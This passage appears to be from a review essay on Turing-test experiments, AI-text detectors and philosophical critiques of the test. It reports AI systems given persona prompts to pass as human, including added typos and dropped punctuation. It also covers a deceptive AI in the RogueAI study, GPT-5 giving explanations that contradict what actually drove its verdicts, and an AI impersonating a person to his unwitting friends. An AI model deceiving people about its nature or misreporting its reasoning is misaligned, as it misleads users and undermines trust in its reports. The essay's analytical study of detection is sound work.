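- whether the people who chose the conversations knew which speaker was the machine, or how earlier judges had voted;
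- which rules they applied only to people or only to machines, such as removing interruptions or confessions of being an AI;
- who spoke first in each conversation, and who asked and who answered;
- how many different conversations the judges read, and how many judges read each one;
- the accuracy for each machine and each group of judges, as well as any pooled figure.

Researchers should also publish the results for the conversations they removed, if judges saw them. Without those results, someone who knew that judges were right in 304 of the 557 San Diego pairs, and that 466 other games existed, could say only that accuracy in the full set was between 30% (if judges got every missing game wrong) and 75% (if they got every one right). Jones and Bergen published the counts for every machine, so anyone can check that accuracy was 53% and see which machines produced that figure.

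## Is the difference absent, or do judges miss it?

When judges score near 50%, there may be no difference for them to find, or they may be missing one. If a machine's texts have the same statistical distribution as people's, no judge can do better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of encoding. If the texts do differ but the judge overlooks or misreads the difference, they call it a failure of readout. Human accuracy alone can't show which failure occurred.

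When a judge sees one human text and one AI text in random order, the information in the texts sets a limit on accuracy:

best possible accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

D, the total variation distance, measures how much pairs with the human text first differ statistically from pairs with it second. It is 0 if the two kinds of pair are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Nobody can measure D directly, but any judge who beats chance sets a minimum for it. If one judge is right 90% of the time in the long run, D is at least 0.8, even if every other judge is guessing. Researchers can therefore look for differences that judges missed by giving the same texts to better judges, which are usually programs.

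### Two answers to the same story

Zhao and colleagues took their texts from the Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand what others are thinking. The person taking it reads a short story involving something such as a lie or a misunderstanding, then explains in writing what a character meant or did. They collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to eight stories, and used only fully correct answers so that judges couldn't identify a machine because it had misunderstood the story.

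The study used pairs of answers, one written by a human and the other by GPT-4 (119 pairs) or GPT-5 (120 pairs). Each of 3,824 people read one story and one pair. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's, and all then explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

| Judge | AI answers came from | d' when asked for the AI | d' when asked for the human |
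|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (about 77% right) | 1.10 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (28%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (91%) | 2.01 (90%) |

These d' values lack the √2 adjustment for forced choices, and the percentages are estimates. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' for each pair from only eight judgements per question. Their correction for perfect scores limits d' to about 2.56, so GPT-5's 2.09 is closer to perfect than it looks.

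People found GPT-5's answers much harder to spot than GPT-4's. When they had to find the human, they did only slightly better than chance, and an experiment with 100 judges instead of 960 would probably not have detected that small advantage.

### A classifier with twelve measurements

To find out how much information the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues measured twelve features of each one, including its length, punctuation, typos and needless repetition. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight:

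log-odds that the human answer came first = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>x<sub>12</sub>

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant. The classifier got 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs right (95% interval for GPT-5, 87.5% to 97.5%). GPT-5's answers were closer to people's than GPT-4's were (p = 0.034), but they were still easy for the classifier to distinguish.

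The classifier's 92.5% accuracy may be somewhat too high. Zhao and colleagues used cross-validation to choose one of its settings, but they don't say whether they tested the classifier on pairs it hadn't been fitted to. With twelve features and only 120 pairs, a classifier can fit some of the chance variation. But if the labels were random, such fitting would produce an accuracy of only about 63%, so it can't explain most of the result. GPT-5 also scored about 90% as a judge without being fitted to these pairs.

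Zhao and colleagues chose the features by reading the judges' explanations, so judges had mentioned them. The classifier had an advantage over the judges because it learned from labelled examples how much each feature counted and in which direction. The human judges saw one pair each and got no feedback. Their scores show that they failed to use the available information, but don't rule out that they could learn to use it.

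### Looking for the longer answer

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and human judges correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not longer, and differed from people's mainly in their denser punctuation and fewer typos. Judges made little use of these differences and still gave considerable weight to length.

To measure how well judges used the features, Zhao and colleagues fitted a second set of weights that predicted the judges' choices. They compared these weights (r) with the classifier's (e):

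alignment = (e · r) / (|e| |r|)

Alignment is 1 if the judges weighed the features in the same proportions as the classifier, and −1 if they read every feature the wrong way round. Among people looking for the AI, alignment fell from 0.78 with GPT-4's answers to 0.62 with GPT-5's. Among people looking for the human, it fell from 0.70 to 0.35. GPT-5 scored 0.92 as a judge under both instructions. People's accuracy therefore seems to have dropped both because the answers had become more alike and because people were worse at using the remaining differences.

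Frequent chatbot users had adapted. They were better than other people at finding the AI when the answers came from GPT-5, though chatbot use had made no difference with GPT-4, and they relied on punctuation and typos instead of length. The advantage didn't appear among people looking for the human, and frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to chatbots.

People can miss a consistent cue in other tasks too. In *RogueAI* (2026), a pilot study in Italy, players talked with AI systems and tried to detect deception. They were right 56.6% of the time over 415 sessions. The deceptive AI gave shorter, more hedged and less helpful replies, but players didn't use these cues.

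### Asking for "the human" or "the AI"

Since each pair contained exactly one AI answer, finding the AI and finding the human were logically the same task. Yet people were more accurate when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human, by about 5 percentage points with GPT-4's answers and 10 with GPT-5's. Both differences are statistically significant.

People may have clearer ideas about how AI writes than about how people write. Judges looking for the AI can check for those signs, while judges looking for the human may look for warmth or originality, which correct answers to comprehension questions seldom show. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the lower alignment among judges looking for the human.

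The wording of the question could matter in live tests as well. The San Diego judges had to choose the witness that seemed human, and they might have scored differently if asked to pick the AI. They wouldn't necessarily have done better, because wrong ideas about how AI behaves partly misled them. Researchers could test this by randomly giving each judge one of the two questions.

GPT-4 favoured the longer answer under both instructions, so it would have seemed able to detect its own writing in a study that asked it only to pick out the AI.

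### Good verdicts with bad explanations

GPT-5 was good at detecting its own answers but poor at explaining how it did so. It named many of the features that predicted its choices, but was often wrong about whether they predicted a choice of AI or human. For example, it said that an analytical tone and a high level of detail were signs of AI, but it was more likely to judge an answer human if it had either feature. People's explanations matched their choices better.

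A machine judge's stated reasons can mislead anyone who wants to learn from them or use them as evidence. A teacher who asks a chatbot why an essay seems AI-written could get a plausible reason that is the opposite of what led to the verdict, even when the verdict is correct.

### Machine judges and the San Diego chats

The story answers weren't conversations, and Zhao and colleagues hadn't told the models to imitate people. Telling GPT-5 to add typos and leave out punctuation might have removed the two main cues that gave it away.

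Hager and colleagues tested machine judges on models that were trying to pass as human. In their Inverse Turing Bench, a program gets both transcripts from each of 557 San Diego games and must identify the human witness. The language models used as judges were told to ignore the original judge's messages and consider only the witnesses, but were given no labelled examples.

| Judge | All 557 pairs | AI without persona (286 pairs) | AI with persona (271 pairs) |
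|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89.4% | 79% to 91% | At least 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| The original human judges | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, did best when given only the witnesses' messages. With the human judge's messages included, it scored 86.2%. The two ranges in its row are calculated from its 59 mistakes. If its 59% accuracy on the 61 ELIZA pairs also comes from the witness-only version, 25 of those mistakes involved ELIZA. The other 34 could all have involved machines with the persona, so its accuracy on pairs with those machines was at least 87%.

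The human scores come from the people who held the conversations, so they don't show how well people would do at the programs' task of reading finished transcripts.

### What the persona hid, and from whom

The persona also worked against language models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught nearly every machine without it, but did only modestly better than chance against machines with it. They were still misled less than human judges, who did worse than chance against those machines.

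The persona prompt, which Hager and colleagues reproduce, required the models to omit apostrophes, never end a sentence with a full stop and keep most replies under five words. These rules would have removed much of the punctuation that gave GPT-5 away in the story answers. But GPTZero could still tell these witnesses from people, so they must have differed in some other way. Perhaps the models followed the rules too consistently, since few people who text casually leave out every full stop. Hager and colleagues analysed the judges' errors in more detail but chose not to publish a list of cues, because developers could use it to tune their systems to the benchmark.

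GPTZero works differently from a language model that reads a chat and gives an opinion. Hager and colleagues describe it as a detector that uses the probability of each word, or part of a word, given the text before it. Language models tend to produce likely words, so very predictable text suggests that a model wrote it. Playing a teenager changes which words a model uses, but may not make them as unpredictable as a real teenager's.

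This method has an obvious weakness with ELIZA, which isn't a language model. GPTZero's 59% accuracy on the ELIZA pairs could easily be chance, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 got every pair right. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. They suggest combining the two approaches, which seems sensible given these results.

GPTZero's 89.4% also depends on having two chats to compare. When it classified each witness separately, as someone checking a single stranger would have to, it was right 77.4% of the time. The formula for forced choices predicts that a judge with this accuracy would score about 86% on pairs, so most of the improvement comes from the comparison.

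Detectors can be much more accurate on ordinary prose. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and its performance largely held up on passages of under 50 words. Even short texts can therefore contain plenty of evidence of their source, though the study didn't test chats in which a model was playing a character.

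### Judges that are newer than the witnesses

The best machine judges on the benchmark were released after the models they were judging. Text from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 had spread by then, and Hager and colleagues warn that the newer models may have learned to recognise it during training. The San Diego transcripts are also public, so some judges may have been trained on the games themselves.

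The older judges did badly, with GPT-4 scoring 48% and GPT-3.5 40%. They are also weaker models, so their scores don't show whether the newer judges did better because of ability or familiarity. Size mattered too, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47% or less even though it is newer than the witnesses.

Because GPT-5 was both the AI writer and the judge, its success with the story answers suggests that a judge needn't be newer than the writer. However, a model may find its own style especially easy to recognise, and those answers weren't disguised. A better test would use new games in which the witnesses have a persona, with judge models from other companies released no later than the witnesses. This would also be closer to the situation people face when a new model comes out.

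Until someone runs such a test, the benchmark is good evidence that people missed information in the 2025 chats, but weaker evidence that today's detectors could catch today's models.

### When machines judge worse than people

In the speech test described in *Human or Machine?*, nine general-purpose AI models judged the recordings and averaged 45% accuracy. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%, compared with 73% for people. A judge who always answered "machine" would have scored higher than all nine models.

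The d' values in this table are calculated from the accuracy on real people and on speech systems.

| Judge | Real people recognised | Speech systems caught | Synthetic scripts caught | d' for speech systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 70% | 84% | 64% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 73% | 58% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 96% | 27% | 1% | 1.2 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 85% | 73% | −0.2 |
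| Specially trained judge | 95% | 97% | 93% | 3.6 |

GPT-4o Audio was right only 41% of the time overall, partly because it called almost everything human. It distinguished speech systems from people better than Gemini did, and a stricter threshold for calling a speaker human would have raised its score considerably. It showed no such ability with the synthetic scripts, which it called human even more often than it did real people. SeaLLMs-Audio called nearly everything a machine and showed no sign of being able to tell the difference.

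The researchers built their trained judge from Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the nine models that had failed. Using 1,056 labelled dialogues, they trained it to rate 18 aspects of how human a recording sounds, such as intonation and hesitation. A simple classifier then combined the ratings into a verdict. Accuracy rose from 42% to 96%, whereas a standard method of further training raised it only to 57%. The recordings therefore contained enough information to tell AI from human, but the original model hadn't used it.

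Because the training and test recordings came from the same project, the judge could have learned to recognise something irrelevant, such as the studio's acoustics. The researchers checked this with 192 dialogues from three other collections, and the judge classified 97% of them correctly. This makes that explanation less likely, but each collection contained only people or only synthetic voices, so the judge could still have relied on differences in how the collections were recorded.

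Machine judges also did worse than people in a group-chat experiment. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in four-member chat rooms. After three minutes, every person and model had to say which of the others were human. People scored 72% and the models 47%, mainly because the models called too many participants human. The AI participants' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes, so the models were missing visible differences.

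The experiment had only 17 human participants, and all four models were fairly small. Its scoring is also unclear. Di Maio and colleagues say an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. Guessing would then score 12.5%, and the models did far better than that. But they also report measures that suggest they scored each participant separately, in which case 47% could be no better than guessing.

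*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), a Digital Trends article, reports an even lower figure from a study in which seven chatbots identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. The chatbots may have called nearly everyone human, as GPT-4o Audio did, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that they couldn't tell AI from humans.

### What success and failure prove

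If a program reliably beats chance on new texts, those texts contain information about their source, even if people didn't notice it and the program can't explain its answers. GPTZero's results therefore show that when San Diego judges chose a machine with the persona over a real person, the transcripts often contained evidence that could have corrected them. This applies to the longer chats that the benchmark kept, and the very short ones may have contained less evidence.

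A classifier's success doesn't show what information it uses. It may detect a microphone, a formatting habit or a rule in the prompt, and it may fail when that detail changes. Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on some of the San Diego pairs and tested it on the rest. It was right 78% of the time, but they point out that the model may just have learned patterns specific to this collection.

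A detector's failure proves much less than a success, because another detector may succeed on the same texts. Hager and colleagues found that a classifier using only the frequency of the witnesses' words scored 47% on the San Diego pairs. DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and measures how much less probable it becomes, scored 46%. From those two results alone, the human and AI chats would have seemed indistinguishable, but GPTZero told them apart 89% of the time.

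People's failure to detect a difference is no better as evidence that none exists. Harvard's D3, a research institute, summarises a study in which people were close to chance at telling AI from human work in tasks such as image captioning and word association, while simple trained classifiers did well.

Repeated failures would be better evidence if the detectors were strong and had many labelled examples of the same machine using the same prompt. Even then, the failures would not set an upper limit on D, because a better detector might succeed. Researchers who want to claim that a machine's conversations are indistinguishable from people's should at least train such a detector, test it on conversations it hasn't seen, and report its accuracy alongside the human judges' accuracy.

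## Does hard to tell mean humanlike?

A judge who can't tell which partner is the AI has failed to find a difference. Concluding that the machine is humanlike requires a further premise, and going on to conclude that it is intelligent requires another.

| From | To | Premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can't tell | The conversations were alike | Judges would have noticed any difference that matters |
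| The conversations were alike | The machine converses like a person | It would do as well with other judges, on other subjects and for longer |
| The machine converses like a person | The machine is intelligent | Only something intelligent can converse like a person |

The first premise is false for many of the San Diego chats, because a detector could usually identify machines that the judges missed. The second is doubtful for any five-minute test, since a few messages of small talk are a narrow sample of conversation. Most of the philosophical debate is about the third.

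Shieber sets out Turing's reasoning for the third step. In practice, we can only determine intelligence from behaviour, and people's conversation shows that they are intelligent. So anything that people mistake for a person because of its conversation must be intelligent too. An intelligent machine could still fail the test, so failing doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence.

The difficulty of knowing other minds gives this reasoning some support. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, points out that the only way to know whether another body has a mind is to be that body, so in practice we all use some form of Turing test on one another. Accepting this evidence from a person but rejecting it from a machine then seems arbitrary. But Harnad's standard is that the machine can do everything a body with a mind can do, and typing is a small part of that. We also know that other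 people are built much as we are, which isn't true of a machine. The appeal to fairness therefore works only if how a witness produces its replies doesn't matter.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

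Block argues that judges may be too easily fooled by a mindless program or may reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. To avoid both problems, Block drops the judge and considers a stronger definition, under which a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. Block then describes a machine that meets this definition but does not think.

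In Block's thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are sensible, such as the replies his Aunt Bertha might give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It can do this for an hour, whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

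Block answers several objections:

- **The machine is impossibly large.** If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, the machine needs about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.
- **It works only up to a fixed length.** So do people, who die. Nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.
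- **Block is changing the meaning of "intelligent".** Block's answer is a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant, but once we learn the method we stop crediting the player with the brilliance. Our ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances.
- **Intelligence requires a method that avoids such an enormous search.** Anyone who adds this condition has accepted Block's main point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine.

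*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the behavioural view by arguing that what the machine says, rather than its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. This defence requires a flaw in what the machine says. An obvious candidate is that it doesn't know about anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe wouldn't know the news either, which seems to answer that particular objection.

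Block's argument refutes the claim that intelligence consists in passing the test. It is weaker against the claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the machine. By the figures above, even a San Diego chat, in which the judge typically sent each witness four messages, would require about 10<sup>60</sup> stored replies. That is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so no language model can be passing by looking up whole conversations.

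Block also suggests a more practical threat, a hybrid that combines a small stock of stored conversations with some tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. Small talk makes this easier because many judges ask much the same things. Passing a short, chatty test is therefore weak evidence of thought, while passing a long test with demanding questions would be much stronger evidence.

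Segersven and Henttonen think that critics such as Block underestimate how much competence fluent interaction takes. That is a fair point about evidence, but competence at conversation may still fall short of thought. Bayne and Williams titled their 2023 comment, which Jones and Bergen cite, *The Turing test is not a good benchmark for thought in LLMs*. If Block is right that the way a system produces its replies matters, a win rate can't settle whether language models think, because it doesn't show how they produce their replies.

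### Questions that only a human life could answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argues that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. The test would then detect only human intelligence.

French compares the Turing test to a test for flight devised by philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They watch a seagull and a machine on radar, and certify the machine as able to fly only if they can never tell the two apart. Jets, helicopters and bats all fail, and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere would. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that something can't fly. Similarly, the fact that judges caught GPT-4o when it had no persona doesn't show that it was less intelligent than the students it played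 against.

French's method for catching machines uses what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread", for example, because experience has linked the two. A judge could also ask for ratings from 0 to 10:

- How plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal?
- How plausible is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear?
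- How good are dry leaves as a hiding place?

"Flugly" suggests "ugly", "snugly" and "cuddly", so it suits a teddy bear better than a glamorous film star. Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 rating questions of this kind to a group of people from the same culture. The judge then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks the one whose ratings are closer to the group's averages as the human.

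In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions. Turney's program estimated how closely two words were related by searching the web for pages where they occurred together. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple questions because it couldn't take account of context or of how the concepts were related. It adds that a clever judge could unmask the program even if it answered many questions well.

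That exchange concerned a program far simpler than a language model, so its failure is weak evidence of what a machine could learn from text. French's scoring rule also has a flaw that would help a good language model. If a typical person's ratings are 2 points away from the group's averages and a machine's are only 1 point away, the judge will pick the machine as the human. A judge would do better to check whether a witness's ratings differ from the average in the way one person's usually do.

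Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether a machine needs human experience to pass. Questions about human experience were among the San Diego judges' least successful at identifying the AI. But Segersven and Henttonen describe a test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang and the facts, yet couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Neither test used French's rating questions, so his stronger claim that enough of them would always expose a machine remains open.

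### Looking for a difference and not finding one

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford object to the test's experimental design. Psychology students learn early not to build a study around finding no difference, because researchers who looked harder might have found one. When a machine passes, it may be intelligent, or the judge may not have been clever enough to ask revealing questions. To decide between these explanations, we need to know which questions are revealing, and that leads back to the kind of dispute about what intelligence is that Turing had hoped to avoid.

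Hayes and Ford use Turing's man-woman game to show how the test depends on its judges. According to research they cite, American women tend to use more colour words than men, and may distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this can use it, so a man who wants to win must know it too. Each new discovery about how men and women talk makes the game harder, so the test has no fixed standard for players to meet.

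Jones and Bergen answer the objection about null results with the ELIZA control and with GPT-4.5's win rate above 50%. The control doesn't show what better judges would have found. The win rate isn't a null result, but only because it shows a difference between the machine and humans, so it can't also show that the two are indistinguishable.

Hayes and Ford also complain that the test can only register complete success. For example, a man pretending to be a woman would almost always lose if he seemed unfeminine in 10% of what he said. This objection is weaker against modern experiments, which pool many games and report win rates from 22% to 73%. These rates measure degrees of success, though they may not measure progress toward intelligence.

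Another of Hayes and Ford's complaints has aged better. They argue that to win, a machine must hide its inhuman talents and always attend to the impression it makes, so researchers who aim at the test will build "an artificial con artist". They compare such imitation to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane, which makes it more like a bird but no better at flying. One early Loebner Prize winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human speed. Language models now get similar instructions in their persona prompts.

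### What easy contests reward

Shieber criticises the restrictions of the 1991 Loebner contest rather than Turing's idea. The organisers confined each conversation to one subject to make the contest easier for programs, but Shieber points out that limiting the subject doesn't limit the task. Withdrawing money from a bank account is a limited task, while a conversation about finance can lead almost anywhere. The referees had trouble deciding where a subject ended, and one thought a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo fell outside the subject of Washington.

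The restrictions favoured what Shieber calls "PARRY's finesse", which is choosing a character whose normal behaviour includes the program's failures. The term comes from PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, parodied the idea by proposing to simulate a patient who never responds, which would take only a typewriter with no computer attached.

Shieber doubts that such contests even encourage progress. He imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, won by someone with springs on their shoes. Because the next contest is only a year away, everyone sensibly works on bigger springs, which leaves no time to invent the wing.

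The recent experiments let judges ask anything, so they avoid the worst of these problems. But the persona of a vague, introverted teenager also makes short or evasive answers seem natural, and judges who have only five minutes and stick to small talk restrict the test almost as much as a rule would. Rahimov and colleagues propose tests without these limits, in which witnesses might have to build a website, prepare a presentation or place an online order, and the human might be an expert programmer. They argue that a machine that remained indistinguishable from a human across such long and varied tasks would have shown human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world. Block's logical point would still stand, but simple tricks would be a much less plausible explanation. The judge would also learn something from the work itself, whether or not the machine seemed human.

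### Can a machine be more human than people?

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in San Diego raises the question of how an AI can seem more human than people do. Rahimov and colleagues blame the experiment for any win rate above 50%.

The 50% limit on a machine's win rate is correct for an ideal judge. A judge who knew exactly how often people and machines produce each kind of conversation would always pick the witness more likely to be human, and would be right at least half the time. The machine's best strategy would be to copy people perfectly, which would let it win half the time.

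Real judges have to rely on their own ideas of how people and machines write. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits those ideas, so a machine can win by matching them better than real people do. Colloquial language misled the Finnish judges in this way, even though the procedure was sound. The 50% limit therefore applies to ideal judges, not to those who took part.

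If Jones and Bergen are right, a machine's advantage should shrink when judges learn that their idea of a person is mistaken. Consistent with this, the Czech readers who got feedback on AI-written passages gave up misleading rules, but they weren't judging live conversations. Jones and Bergen also expect results to change quickly as people's expectations of machines change. A win rate would then depend as much on who the judges were and when they were tested as on the machine.

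Jones and Bergen also argue that some people, like GPT-4.5, would win most of their games. A simple model can estimate how common such people would be. Suppose each conversation gives the judge an impression of how human the witness is, and these impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for people and machines. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate then means that its average conversation seemed more human than about 80% of real people's conversations. The share of people who would match that win rate depends on how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between people rather than from good and bad games. If half does, about one person in seven would win at least 73% of games against other people. If a fifth does, about one in thirty would.

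So a win rate of 73% may well be within the human range. But this argument shows that GPT-4.5 could resemble an unusually convincing person, which isn't what the test is supposed to establish. Judges didn't treat it like a typical person. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that doing significantly "better" than people could, in one sense, count as failing a test of indistinguishability. To find out how common such convincing people are, researchers would need games between two human witnesses, which the San Diego experiments didn't include.

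Hayes and Ford say that half the human population would fail the test because the judge must call one of the two players a machine. Games between two humans would clarify this remark. A typical person would win about half of these games, which is a pass on the usual standard. People who seem less human than average would win less than half, but they would still be human, so an individual's score can't measure humanity.

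Kabbach suggested another reason why real people may lose. Witnesses compete to seem normal, so they act as they think a normal person should, and the judge ends up comparing two performances. Kabbach thought models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their developers aim for correct and exceptional behaviour rather than ordinary behaviour with ordinary mistakes. The models' poor results without a persona fit this view. Kabbach allowed that training on suitable data might produce the right mistakes, but in San Diego a prompt was enough to convince most judges, whether or not the models' mistakes were typical of people.

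### Replacing, deceiving and belonging

A pass can be interpreted more narrowly than as evidence of intelligence. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Their results support the claim that a system can do this in short text chats between strangers. The judges were looking for a machine, so people with no reason to suspect one would probably notice even less often.

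Jones and Bergen go further, suggesting that such systems could replace people in jobs that involve brief conversations, and in relationships with friends, colleagues or romantic partners. The evidence for this is much weaker. A customer who doesn't realize that a support agent is a machine will still notice if it doesn't solve the problem. Friends and partners can also draw on years of shared history, which the San Diego judges didn't have.

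The test can also measure deception, meaning whether judges falsely believe that a machine is a person. Guessing alone can produce a 50% win rate, even if nobody believes that the machine is human. If random guesses split evenly, a 73% win rate means that at least 46% of judges were misled. For Llama's overall 56%, the minimum is 12%. Judges' confidence ratings could help separate false beliefs from guesses, although judges may also be confident for bad reasons.

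Segersven and Henttonen prefer to treat the test as a measure of whether a system can credibly present itself as a member of a particular social world. They draw on two decades of research in which sociologists, including Harry Collins and Robert Evans, used imitation games to study whether outsiders could pass as members of a group. Passing depends on both the outsider's fluency and the judges' ability to recognise members of their own group. Members usually acquire the necessary knowledge by taking part in the group for a long time, and much of it is hard to put into words.

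On this reading, a machine that passes with one group of judges may fail with another. This would explain the San Diego students' advantage over the Prolific workers, if it came from shared knowledge of their university. It also gives researchers a reason to compare groups instead of looking for one universal score. But a machine can pass because its judges use poor criteria. Segersven and Henttonen recognise that their overall score can't separate skilful imitation from weak judging, so they also studied the judges' reasons. These showed that style had misled many judges, so the Finnish result is better evidence that the model could exploit expectations about Finns than that it had a Finn's knowledge of Finnish life.

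### Seeming human and seeming like someone

A machine can seem human without seeming like any particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues tested the harder task of imitating a specific person in their Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats in a shared chat room with two people, a friend (the target) and an impostor pretending to be that friend. All three know one another. The judge has up to ten minutes to say which is the real friend. The players must discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent easy questions about shared memories like past birthday presents.

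Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with ten groups of three people. Judges identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57% (95% interval 39% to 73%), which is compatible with guessing. Each round had about 64 messages, making the chats much longer than San Diego's, but the judges were still unsure who was who. The set problems may have removed much of the information friends normally use to recognize each other.

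The researchers then built an AI impostor of their lead author. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its prompt included a personality test, a description of the author's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages that the author and his contacts had exchanged over about ten years. Twenty of the author's friends took part without knowing that any player was an AI.

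| Who competed to seem like the target | Judge's choice |
|---|---|
| The real friend against a human impostor | Real friend in 17 of 30 rounds |
| The AI against a human impostor, with the author absent | AI in 7 of 10 |
| The author against the AI | Author in 13 of 20 |

The last two results are also compatible with guessing. The 95% interval for the AI's success against human impostors runs from 40% to 89%, and the interval for the author's success against the AI runs from 43% to 82%. If friends could really pick out the author 65% of the time, a 20-round experiment would fail to detect this about three times in four, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 85 rounds. The author also had to handle two chats at once, which may have made him less convincing.

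Wellyanto and colleagues separate three claims that a simple pass mark would combine: that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, that it beats the author himself, and that judges can't tell it from him. The human impostors allow a test of the first claim, much like the man in Turing's original game. They also provide a benchmark for the AI's performance against the author. The AI fooled judges in 7 of 20 rounds (35%), while human impostors competing against real friends did so in 13 of 30 (43%). There were too few rounds to show which was better, and the two groups of participants were different.

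At the end, the researchers asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and 6 said they had suspected it. The other 14 apparently took the AI for some human, even though several of them had correctly rejected it as the author. This is the study's clearest sign that an AI can pass as human without passing as the author. The measure is rough, because the question itself may have prompted suspicion, and the researchers didn't measure how often people suspect an AI after a game with only human players.

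The friends' comments suggest that the AI overdid the author's style. One noticed too many emojis, and another said it used his "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, when he usually saves it for the end. The author would also have pushed back when someone called the players incompetent, but the AI didn't. Yet five of the seven judges who chose the AI over the author said they had relied on style. Exaggeration may persuade judges who have only a general idea of someone, but help those who remember when that person uses a phrase to spot the AI.

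Shared history helped at least one judge, who recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange and didn't respond. In another game, it brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the judge wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. A stranger would have had no reason to find either conversation odd. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a related study, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations of a person's messages were far more convincing to strangers than to acquaintances.
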